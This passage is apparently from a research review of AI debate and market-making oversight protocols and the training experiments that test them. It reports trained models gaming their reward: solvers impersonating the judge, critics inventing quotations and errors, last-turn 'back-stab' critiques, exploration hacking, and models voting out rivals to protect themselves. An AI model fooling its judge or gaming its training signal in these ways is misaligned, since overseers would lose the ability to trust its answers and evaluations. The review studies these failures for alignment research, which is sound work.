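The predictor is penalized for being wrong about the judge, while the adversary is rewarded for the size of each change. The adversary's reward doesn't come out of the predictor's, so the two amounts need not match. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator is a market maker that no one subsidizes, and it loses whatever the prover gains.

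Hanson's payments also cancel when the price returns to where it started, whereas the adversary's rewards accumulate. If three arguments move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, the adversary earns 0.4 each time, or 1.2 in total. A trader who made the same three moves under Hanson's rule would earn no more than one who moved the price to 0.9 once. An adversary that planned ahead could exploit this. If it had two facts that each raised the prediction by 0.2 and two that each lowered it by 0.2, it would earn nothing by presenting them all at once but 0.8 by alternating them.

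Hubinger therefore requires the adversary to be myopic, considering only the reward for its next argument. He credits Katja Grace with an earlier, similar scheme, in which a buyer pays a liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano had given up on that scheme because the liar could earn more by breaking its information into small pieces. Hubinger sees the need for myopia as an advantage. He thinks that any plausible training method needs some form of it, and that developers could more easily check whether a model plans beyond its next step than whether it plans beyond the current debate.

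He also expects the method to cover more arguments than debate does. A debate between two answers produces the best case for each, while the adversary in his method may use any argument that would change the judge's mind. As in debate, the judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and the predictor would then learn to forecast the judge's mistake.

#### What critics replied

Rohin Shah thought that market making could settle fewer questions than debate with the same number of arguments. A debate judge only has to follow one disputed branch of an argument, whereas a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. For example, if the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and each argument can add only two numbers, debaters can halve the disputed list each time and finish in about ten steps. An adversary in Hubinger's scheme needs 1,023 additions,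 because the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's total for half the list. Shah compared debate to PSPACE and market making to NP, in the terms of the 2018 theorem.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves of the list and argue that they add up to the total. If the predictor is already right about shorter lists, this argument gives the right sum. The judge can check a one-number list directly, so accuracy could then spread from short lists to long ones.

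Shah objected that the judge would be trusting answers nobody had checked, which could corrupt the training signal. Outside arithmetic, it is often unclear which questions count as simpler, so the citations might be circular. For example, the predictor's false answer that 2 + 5 = 8 could support its false answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Hubinger thought judges could avoid such circles in theory, Shah doubted they could in practice, and both wanted to see experiments.

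Shah also doubted that training would settle on the truth. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins landed heads, each argument reveals one coin, and the judge estimates the total number of heads by adding half the number of hidden coins to the number of heads revealed. An adversary that reveals 20 random coins shifts the estimate by about half a head each time, earning a reward for each shift. The judge's final estimate is about 502, so the predictor learns to forecast close to 502 instead of 600. If the predictor gave the right answer at the start and never changed it, the adversary would earn nothing, so a reward-seeking adversary has a reason to avoid that state.

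Hubinger answered that such an adversary isn't myopic in his sense, because it considers how its habits affect what the predictor learns. He wanted an adversary that treats the predictor as fixed and picks the best next argument. Shah asked how anyone would train that. Hubinger replied that ordinary training doesn't discourage this kind of myopia, but guaranteeing it would take extra oversight with tools for inspecting the models, and nobody knew whether that would work. Shah contrasted this with zero-sum debate, where he thought one could prove that models trained against each other converge to a Nash equilibrium. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applied market making to language models, in experiments that a later section covers.

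Predictions may also stabilize for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments. One commenter imagined a first argument that manipulates the judge into forming a firm opinion and ignoring everything that follows. No later argument could change the judge's answer, so the predictions would stop moving and the procedure would end as if the judge had heard every side. The commenter added that debate has the same weakness.

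Another asked about questions that take people far longer to settle than any in training. The example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training always stopped after a fixed number of arguments, the predictor might report whatever the judge thought at that point. Hubinger said he would continue each training question until the predictions converged, but that nobody could say how the predictor would behave on a question that took longer than any it had seen.

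## Training experiments with opposed rewards

The proofs in earlier sections describe players at equilibrium. Training starts with a model that plays badly and adjusts it in small steps towards whatever earned more reward, and the proofs don't establish where those steps lead. To close this gap, according to Buhl and colleagues, a developer would have to show that models of a realistic size can play an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that training has settled so that neither debater is still improving, and that neither debater could earn noticeably more with any other policy, including policies far from anything it has tried.

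A proof about the protocol could establish the first point, and diminishing returns from training would support the second. The third is much harder to establish, because a debate between language models is far too large for the algorithms that quickly solve small games, and Buhl and colleagues had no good evidence that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights, would not get stuck in a poor state.

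They guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. One test they suggest is to freeze the first debater and train the second one further. If the first debater's reward barely falls, they would count this as evidence against exploration hacking.

Reaching equilibrium helps only if the reward is accurate. A judge's random mistakes average out over many debates, but debaters can learn to exploit consistent ones. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure, and did not think anyone could make a strong safety argument of this kind in 2025.

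### Early debate training

Both earlier studies that assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 with zero-sum rewards while also training the judge on the correct answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but more skilled debaters did not clearly lead to better verdicts.

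In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate while keeping the judge fixed. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training the model to argue one side without an opponent did not. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read speeches for both sides by models that never saw each other's arguments.

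### Debate before a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a much more capable model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and let it choose its own answers. It played both solver and critic under different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

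Both players could reason privately before writing the text that the judge and the other player saw. The rewards were the vote shares described earlier, r for the solver and 1 − r for the critic, with penalties for breaking the format or length rules. Kenton and colleagues compared this with a baseline in which the judge voted on the solution without hearing a critic. They also trained a solver directly on the correct answers, to estimate how well it could do with a perfect reward. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

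| Training | What sets the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge's votes on the solution | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic | Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| Solver with known answers | Whether the answer is correct | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). These figures combine three baseline runs and four debate runs, but only one run trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

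The larger difference came after the peak. The baseline solver's accuracy fell as training continued, even though its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with a critic levelled off. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is more useful than one that briefly reaches a similar level.

Part of this stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver's role. A solver that learns more slowly will take longer to discover how to fool the judge. Slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the debate-trained solver's accuracy passed the baseline's peak and did not then decline.

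#### How the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. This correlation fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

The baseline solver learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The debate-trained solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic. A critic gains from exposing this trick, but Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand which kinds of cheating debate prevents, or why.

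Tricks for convincing the judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the solver trained on correct answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when a judge set the reward, and this difference grew when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on many others.

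Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had settled by matching solvers and critics from slightly different stages of the run. The solver seemed to stop improving against a given critic after about 40% of training, and the critic after about 25%. They saw no clear cycles in which each player kept finding answers to the other's latest strategy. This supports the second of Buhl and colleagues' three points but provides little evidence about the third, because each player faced only slightly earlier or later versions of its opponent.

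#### A weaker judge and an extra round

In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The baseline solver learned to fool this weaker judge faster. A critique made the judge more reliable, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and a single critique. The stronger judge gained nothing from the reply, apparently because one critique was enough to keep it reliable.

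The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the solver's reply than when it saw only the critique.

#### Instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. The training rewards overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak both with and without a critic. As usual, the critic helped keep the judge reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A goal acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove than one given in a prompt.

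In another experiment with the weakened judge, the critic was told to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones. It invented errors, the judge often believed it, and training did not correct the behaviour. This would be expected from the critic's incentives, because the payoff 1 − r penalizes it for defending a wrong solution but rewards it for successfully attacking a correct one. The solver's accuracy nevertheless improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

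### What opposed rewards taught the critic

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, they called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. In the other, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Under both, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. If it found no real gap in the reasoning by then, it raised quibbles, such as whether the problem involved real or complex numbers.

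In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues add in a blog post that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If a judge rejects every solution, the game is still zero-sum, but correct and incorrect answers both earn nothing, so the solver has no reason to prefer correct ones.

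Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by instructions and penalties, prevented the collapse, but it also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error at length. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it in some way. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, the stable state depended on excluding certain strategies. Once the critic could write long critiques, it had a policy that earned far more reward.

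Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest, because a developer would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They still consider the critic's use of capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws a failing, because a good lawyer would rely on substantive arguments.

The experiment succeeded by this standard because it produced more correct answers, but it did not produce an honest equilibrium, since the critic still tried to mislead the judge. The solver and critic share one set of weights, so the training that made the model a more accurate solver also taught it to mislead a judge when playing critic. Kenton and colleagues leave the broader effect of debate training on deception to future work.

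### Paying the critic for a correct verdict

Kenton and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the critic's reward depended on the correct answer. These are the closest that debate training has come to subsidized payoffs. A frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions, and only the critic learned. The critic earned reward in one experiment for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, and in the other for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

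To compare the second rule with ordinary debate, suppose the reward is again a share of the votes, and six of the eight votes accept the solution:

| | Critic's reward in debate | Critic's reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is correct | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The solution is wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two rules give the critic the same reward when the solution is wrong. When it is correct, debate rewards the critic for votes against it, while the other rule rewards the critic for votes in its favour. If the solver also earned r under that rule, the players' total reward would be 1 for a wrong solution and 2r for a correct one. The subsidy would therefore go entirely to debates about correct solutions, where both players would benefit from an accurate verdict.

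Paying the critic for improving the verdict would create the same incentives, because this change would only subtract an amount that the critic can't affect. The experiment therefore resembles a market maker with a single trader, except that Hanson's rule pays for changes in the logarithm of the probability.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, so it could recognize many of the errors. But when it had to convince the judge, its reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clear training signal, or may have changed its initial assessment too rarely. Removing the reward for misleading the judge gave the critic the right incentive, but it still had trouble conveying its assessments to the judge.

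The slow progress doesn't show that opposed rewards work better. Unlike the critic in this experiment, an ordinary critic can raise its reward by turning the judge against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues also warn that rewards are not directly comparable across these two experiments and the main one. Because the solver was frozen, the experiments could not show whether a critic rewarded this way would train a more accurate solver.

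Any reward based on ground truth requires correct answers, and a developer who has them can train the solver on them directly. A critic might still learn to inform the judge on problems with known answers and then help on problems without them. That would depend on the critic staying honest where nobody can check it, and Friedl and colleagues proved that behavioural feedback cannot guarantee this kind of generalization.

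### Why a similar experiment found more deception

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and critic with zero-sum rewards on the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the solver gave a solution and the critic gave a single critique. In a longer version, the solver then replied and the critic spoke again.

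Training the solver through debate made it more accurate than training it alone against the weak judge, but less accurate than training it on correct answers. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, all the methods did about equally well. Wells and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. They report results from one random seed, and they had spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for the solver-only baseline.

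In the longer version, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It had also learned to agree with the solution in its first critique and then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply, which Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. The stronger judge showed the same trend more slowly.

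The solver's accuracy kept rising anyway. A judge can be wrong most of the time and still reward correct solutions more than incorrect ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. Only 35% of its verdicts are right, but a correct solution earns 0.15 more on average than an incorrect one. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and compared each solver's reward with the average for that question, so a low average did not prevent the solver from learning. If the critic had persuaded the judge to reject everything, this difference in reward would have disappeared. This may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

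Wells and colleagues blame two features of their game. The critic always gains from a rejection and has no separate reason to be honest, and it speaks last. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment has both features, but its judge performed much better, so the features can't fully explain the difference.

Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a task is so easy that nearly all solutions are correct, honest criticism is rarely rewarded, and the critic mostly practices attacking correct solutions. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of solutions were still wrong at peak accuracy, so a critic could often win by finding a real error.

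The length of the critiques is another likely cause. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens a turn, several times the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit, the critic dominated in their experiments too. The two teams also used different models, judges and training methods, and neither varied these one at a time.

Wells and colleagues suggest two remedies that they had not yet tried: having both players make their final statements simultaneously, and giving the critic a large penalty whenever the solver can show that a critique is spurious. If the solver doesn't receive what the critic loses, the penalty makes the game non-zero-sum, as Demski's larger penalty for a defeated argument did. If the judge decides which critiques are spurious, the penalty would have the same weakness of deterring some true objections.

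### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for each role. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human who checks the final claim, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

Guan and Hou's game was not zero-sum, unlike the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed. They trained the estimator on its Brier penalty rather than on its losses to the prover. The prover earned reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct final answers. The larger models supplied the correct answers.

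Neither player learned much. Over as many as 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier penalty fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour changed little from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

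Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in prover-estimator debate don't reliably lead to behaviour that gradient-based training can learn, and that this failure is structural, not merely a result of using small models. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. A Brier penalty with supplied answers trains accuracy more directly than losing bets to an opponent does. An estimator that can't learn from that penalty probably can't assess the claims under any payoff rule.

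The prover's results also conflict with the paper's summary, cited earlier, that agents exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative equilibria. The prover hardly changed in training, so it did not learn to exploit the estimator. Its low reward also suggests that it wasn't finding errors to bet against. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5. An honest estimator should also report about 0.5 when it has no basis for judging a claim. The theorem assumes that the prover is capable and has a stable argument, and this prover met neither condition.

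Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations, and they did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend training the estimator on well-formed claims until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the prover adapt to it. Their results suggest that models need considerable ability before the protocol's incentives can work, but do not show what a model with that ability would learn from those incentives.

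### Experiments that come close to isolating the payoff rule

No one appears to have trained language models in debate, changed only the debaters' payoff rule, and measured whether the answers became more accurate or more honest. Hudson's comparison of accuracy rewards with score differences is the closest in design, but it used small networks forecasting made-up outcomes.

Arnesen and colleagues varied the reward formula, although for a different purpose. If the judge gave a debater's side a probability of p, the debater earned p in one version, ln p in another and ln(p/(1 − p)) in a third. The first and third are constant-sum, since the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1 and 0 respectively. The second is not constant-sum because its total is ln p + ln(1 − p), which is −1.39 when the judge is undecided and −2.41 when the judge is 90% sure of either side.

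Changing a debater's reward from p to ln p changes how it should treat uncertain arguments. Suppose a piece of evidence is equally likely to move the judge's probability p from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1. When the reward is p, a debater expects 0.5 whether or not it presents the evidence. When the reward is ln p, it expects −1.20 if it presents the evidence and −0.69 if it doesn't. The same is true of its opponent, so with the ln p reward both would rather leave the judge undecided.

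In head-to-head debates against a model trained with the first formula, models trained with the second and third won 41% and 42% of the time. These win rates measure persuasion and don't show which formula led the judge to more correct answers. The constant-sum third formula's win rate was only one point higher than the second's, so the small differences had little to do with whether the total was fixed.

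Another of Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests shows that a fixed total reward does little by itself to stop a solver from fooling the judge. They removed the critic and had the judge compare two solutions to the same problem, with the preferred solution earning 1 and the other 0. The solver learned to fool the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The rewards were fully opposed, but neither solution's author could point out errors in the other solution.

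#### Whether the critic needs a reward

A reward has no effect on a critic that doesn't learn. So if training against a fixed critic works as well as training against one that learns, the critic's payoff rule may matter less than whether there is any criticism.

The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs to train alongside the solver. Kenton and colleagues infer that it does, because they report that preliminary debates with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. The result for draws is weak evidence about non-zero-sum payoffs, because a draw that gives each side half the reward leaves the total unchanged. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from optimizing both sides instead of the solver alone, though they imitated training by selecting the best of many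 responses.

*RLAC* (2025) describes a test that uses an outside tool as a more trustworthy referee. A generator writes a biography or a computer program, and a critic predicts one factual error in the biography or one test case that the program will fail. The tool then checks the prediction. If it is correct, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The payoffs are as opposed as in debate, but the critic can't win by inventing an error, because the tool would reject it.

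For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed more than five times as many checks. When *RLAC* replaced the tool's verdicts with random ones in training a smaller model, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level of 62%, even though the rewards were still opposed.

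Freezing the critic gave a less clear result. The smaller model's share of correct facts reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning, but partly because the model wrote less, with about 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22. In programming, the frozen critic's test cases exposed fewer real errors as training went on, falling from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. The generator had learned to avoid the kinds of test that the frozen critic tended to propose.

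*RLAC* combines zero-sum rewards with ground truth. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) also uses ground truth, but its rewards are sometimes shared and sometimes opposed. Its solver first answers a mathematics problem. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the error, and both gain if the solver corrects it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents an error and gains if the solver abandons the correct answer. The choice of critic depends on whether the first answer is correct, so the design doesn't compare the two reward schemes on the same solutions.

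Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, compared two otherwise similar ways of training a model to write legal arguments. In one, an adversary attacked each argument, and the model earned extra reward if its argument survived. The other had neither the adversary nor the extra reward. A separate model, judging the results blind, preferred the competitive version 28 times and the other 29 times, with nine ties. In a follow-up with a stronger adversary, the two versions tied 32 to 32.

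Kim describes the study as underpowered, and an early advantage of 29% on 18 cases disappeared when the sample grew to 29 cases. The competition may also have been weaker than Kim intended, because the survival reward depended on whether the adversary cited the same legal authorities as the model answer. A good opponent cites authorities for the other side, so the adversary's attacks had almost no effect on the reward.

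## Experiments on prompted models that compete or trade

Many experiments on competing language models describe a contest in the prompt but don't train the models on it, so the models respond with the habits they already have. Because they receive no reward, boasting or misleading is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Training on the payoffs described in the prompt could produce quite different behaviour. For example, Kenton and colleagues told a critic to confirm correct solutions, but it largely stopped doing so during training.

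Experiments on prompted models can show how models behave before debate training begins. They are more informative about judges than about debaters, because debate training often uses a prompted model as the judge and doesn't update it.

### All-or-nothing competition

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 in a group discussion. In each round, all four models read the earlier rounds and then wrote proposals simultaneously. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that an evaluator would adopt the winner's proposal, and that the loser would get nothing and lose its place on the platform.

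The models answered difficult search questions and wrote research proposals and short persuasive essays. Another language model scored each text from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory tone, boasting and aggression. The over-competition score is the average of these four scores. The factuality score, from 0 to 1, measures how well web searches supported the claims in a text.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary discussion | Competitive prompt | Competitive prompt and fair judge |
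|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The competitive prompt increased boasting most, followed by inflammatory language and aggression. The fair judge, which commented on the quality of the proposals after each round, reduced all three but also halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments discouraged the guesses that hard searches need.

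In another version, the models voted after each round on which proposal was worst, and the model that wrote it left the discussion. This also reduced over-competition, but the voting became more strategic. On the persuasive essays, the score for voting against a rival out of self-protection rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of zero-sum payoffs, because the competitive prompt combined rivalry, an evaluator and a threat of removal. A warning that the platform would remove all four models if the group did badly would have kept the threat without the rivalry. The models also stood to win by having their own proposals adopted, which gave them a reason to promote those proposals, whereas a critic in a debate wins by finding fault with somebody else's answer. The results do suggest that a model told to win will start training with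 a tendency to exaggerate. Opposed rewards would then strengthen that tendency if the judge found exaggeration convincing.

### Confidence on both sides of a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 debates on six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the experiment with copies of the same model debating each other.

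| Setting | Average after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates where both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that knew their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that saw each other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

One side wins each debate and the other loses, so accurate estimates of their chances of winning must average 50% across the two sides. The final average was 83.3%, about 33 points too high. Prasad and Nguyen call high confidence on both sides a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate, because each model gave its estimate before seeing its opponent's latest speech and two reasonable debaters could both think they were ahead. But differences in information can't explain an average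 above 50% across debates.

Overconfidence would weaken any payoff rule that relies on debaters to concede when they are likely to lose. If conceding earns 0.6 and winning earns 1, a debater with a 50% chance of winning should concede, but it will keep arguing if it believes its chance is 83%.

The results for copies also count against Kovařík's expectation that copies of one model would mostly share beliefs. In these debates, copies on opposite sides each put their own chance of winning at 75% on average, so each expected to gain at the other's expense.

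Training with a Brier penalty might correct the models' overconfidence, because in the experiment they were never told who had won and faced no penalty for overestimating their chances. The experiment doesn't show that opposition caused the overconfidence, because every model had an opponent, and writing a one-sided speech might raise a model's confidence even without one.

### Arguing against a belief

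A debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, in which case it isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and then again with the question reworded. Carro and colleagues discarded any question on which a model's position changed with the wording, which left 145.

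In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions to conflict with the model's own belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that the described judge would favour, whether they expected to face an opponent or argue alone. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was instructed to be objective.

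The models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. However, the models may have won because the judge shared their views. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare each model's arguments for and against its own belief, and GPT-5 rated the arguments against the belief as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. If the better-written arguments lost more often, the winning side's advantage probably came from the position it defended.

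A critic that is rewarded only for opposing a solution must argue against its own belief whenever it believes the solution is correct. These results suggest that it could do so fluently, though perhaps less successfully than when it had found a real error. They also suggest that models will try to please a judge even before training rewards them for it. Making the payoffs non-zero-sum wouldn't remove the incentive to please the judge if the reward still depended on the verdict.

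When debaters took turns, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in each round and so had the last word. In many solver-critic designs the critic speaks last, which could help it win with bad objections under any payoff rule.

### A market without payments

The experiments in *From Competition to Coordination* use market terms, but the models don't buy or sell anything. They follow the steps of Hubinger's proposal without the training that was supposed to create the incentives. One copy of a model, the market maker, plays the predictor, and another copy, the trader, plays the adversary that tries to move the prediction. The market maker gives its own view of a yes-or-no question instead of forecasting a separate judge's view. The process ends after ten predictions, or sooner if the last three are within 0.2 of each other.

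The experiment has no subsidy in Hanson's sense, because no sponsor pays the trader for making the prediction more accurate.

The paper tests 16 models on five sets of questions and compares the market maker's last answer with its first. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Models | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | Common sense | Moral intuitions | Justice |
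|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Seven Qwen3 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Four Llama 3 models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The Llama models' gain on misconceptions came mostly from the largest one, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by an average of 1 point.

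Repeated discussion alone could explain these gains. The first answer is a single attempt, while the last can follow nine more attempts and several arguments. The comparison with the first answer lacks two controls needed to test whether the trader's goal mattered: a market maker that reconsidered the question alone the same number of times, and another that discussed it with a partner who wasn't told to move the prediction.

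The gains do show that the market maker gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. If it started with 70% accuracy and changed a tenth of its answers regardless of whether they were right, it would lose 7 points and gain 3. Its tendency to keep right answers could have come from the arguments or just from the extra thought.

*From Competition to Coordination* also reports accuracy up to 8% higher with a market than with debate, though this is the largest difference rather than the average. According to the paper's conclusion, debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own baseline. In those cases, any advantage the market had in final accuracy came from a better starting point. The comparison therefore gives little reason to replace opposed rewards with a market. The experiments also relied on the assumption that the trader would argue in good faith, but a trader trained to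 move predictions might not.

### Critics that are free to agree

The clearest gains from prompted criticism come from experiments in which the critic didn't have to oppose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compares debate with consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In debate, a proposer solves a problem and a critic decides whether to agree with the solution. After both have argued their positions, a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

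The measure of the judge's performance was macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a label is high only if the judge applies that label to most of the solutions that deserve it and to few that don't. If 80% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked the solution itself: consultancy | Debate |
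|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

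The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says. They call this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings of critic and judge. The first condition is almost a matter of arithmetic, because in the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so the judge improved by roughly the amount of the critic's lead. In the other two pairings, the critic had almost no lead. Those pairings also failed the second condition, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a judge ignores a much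 better critic.

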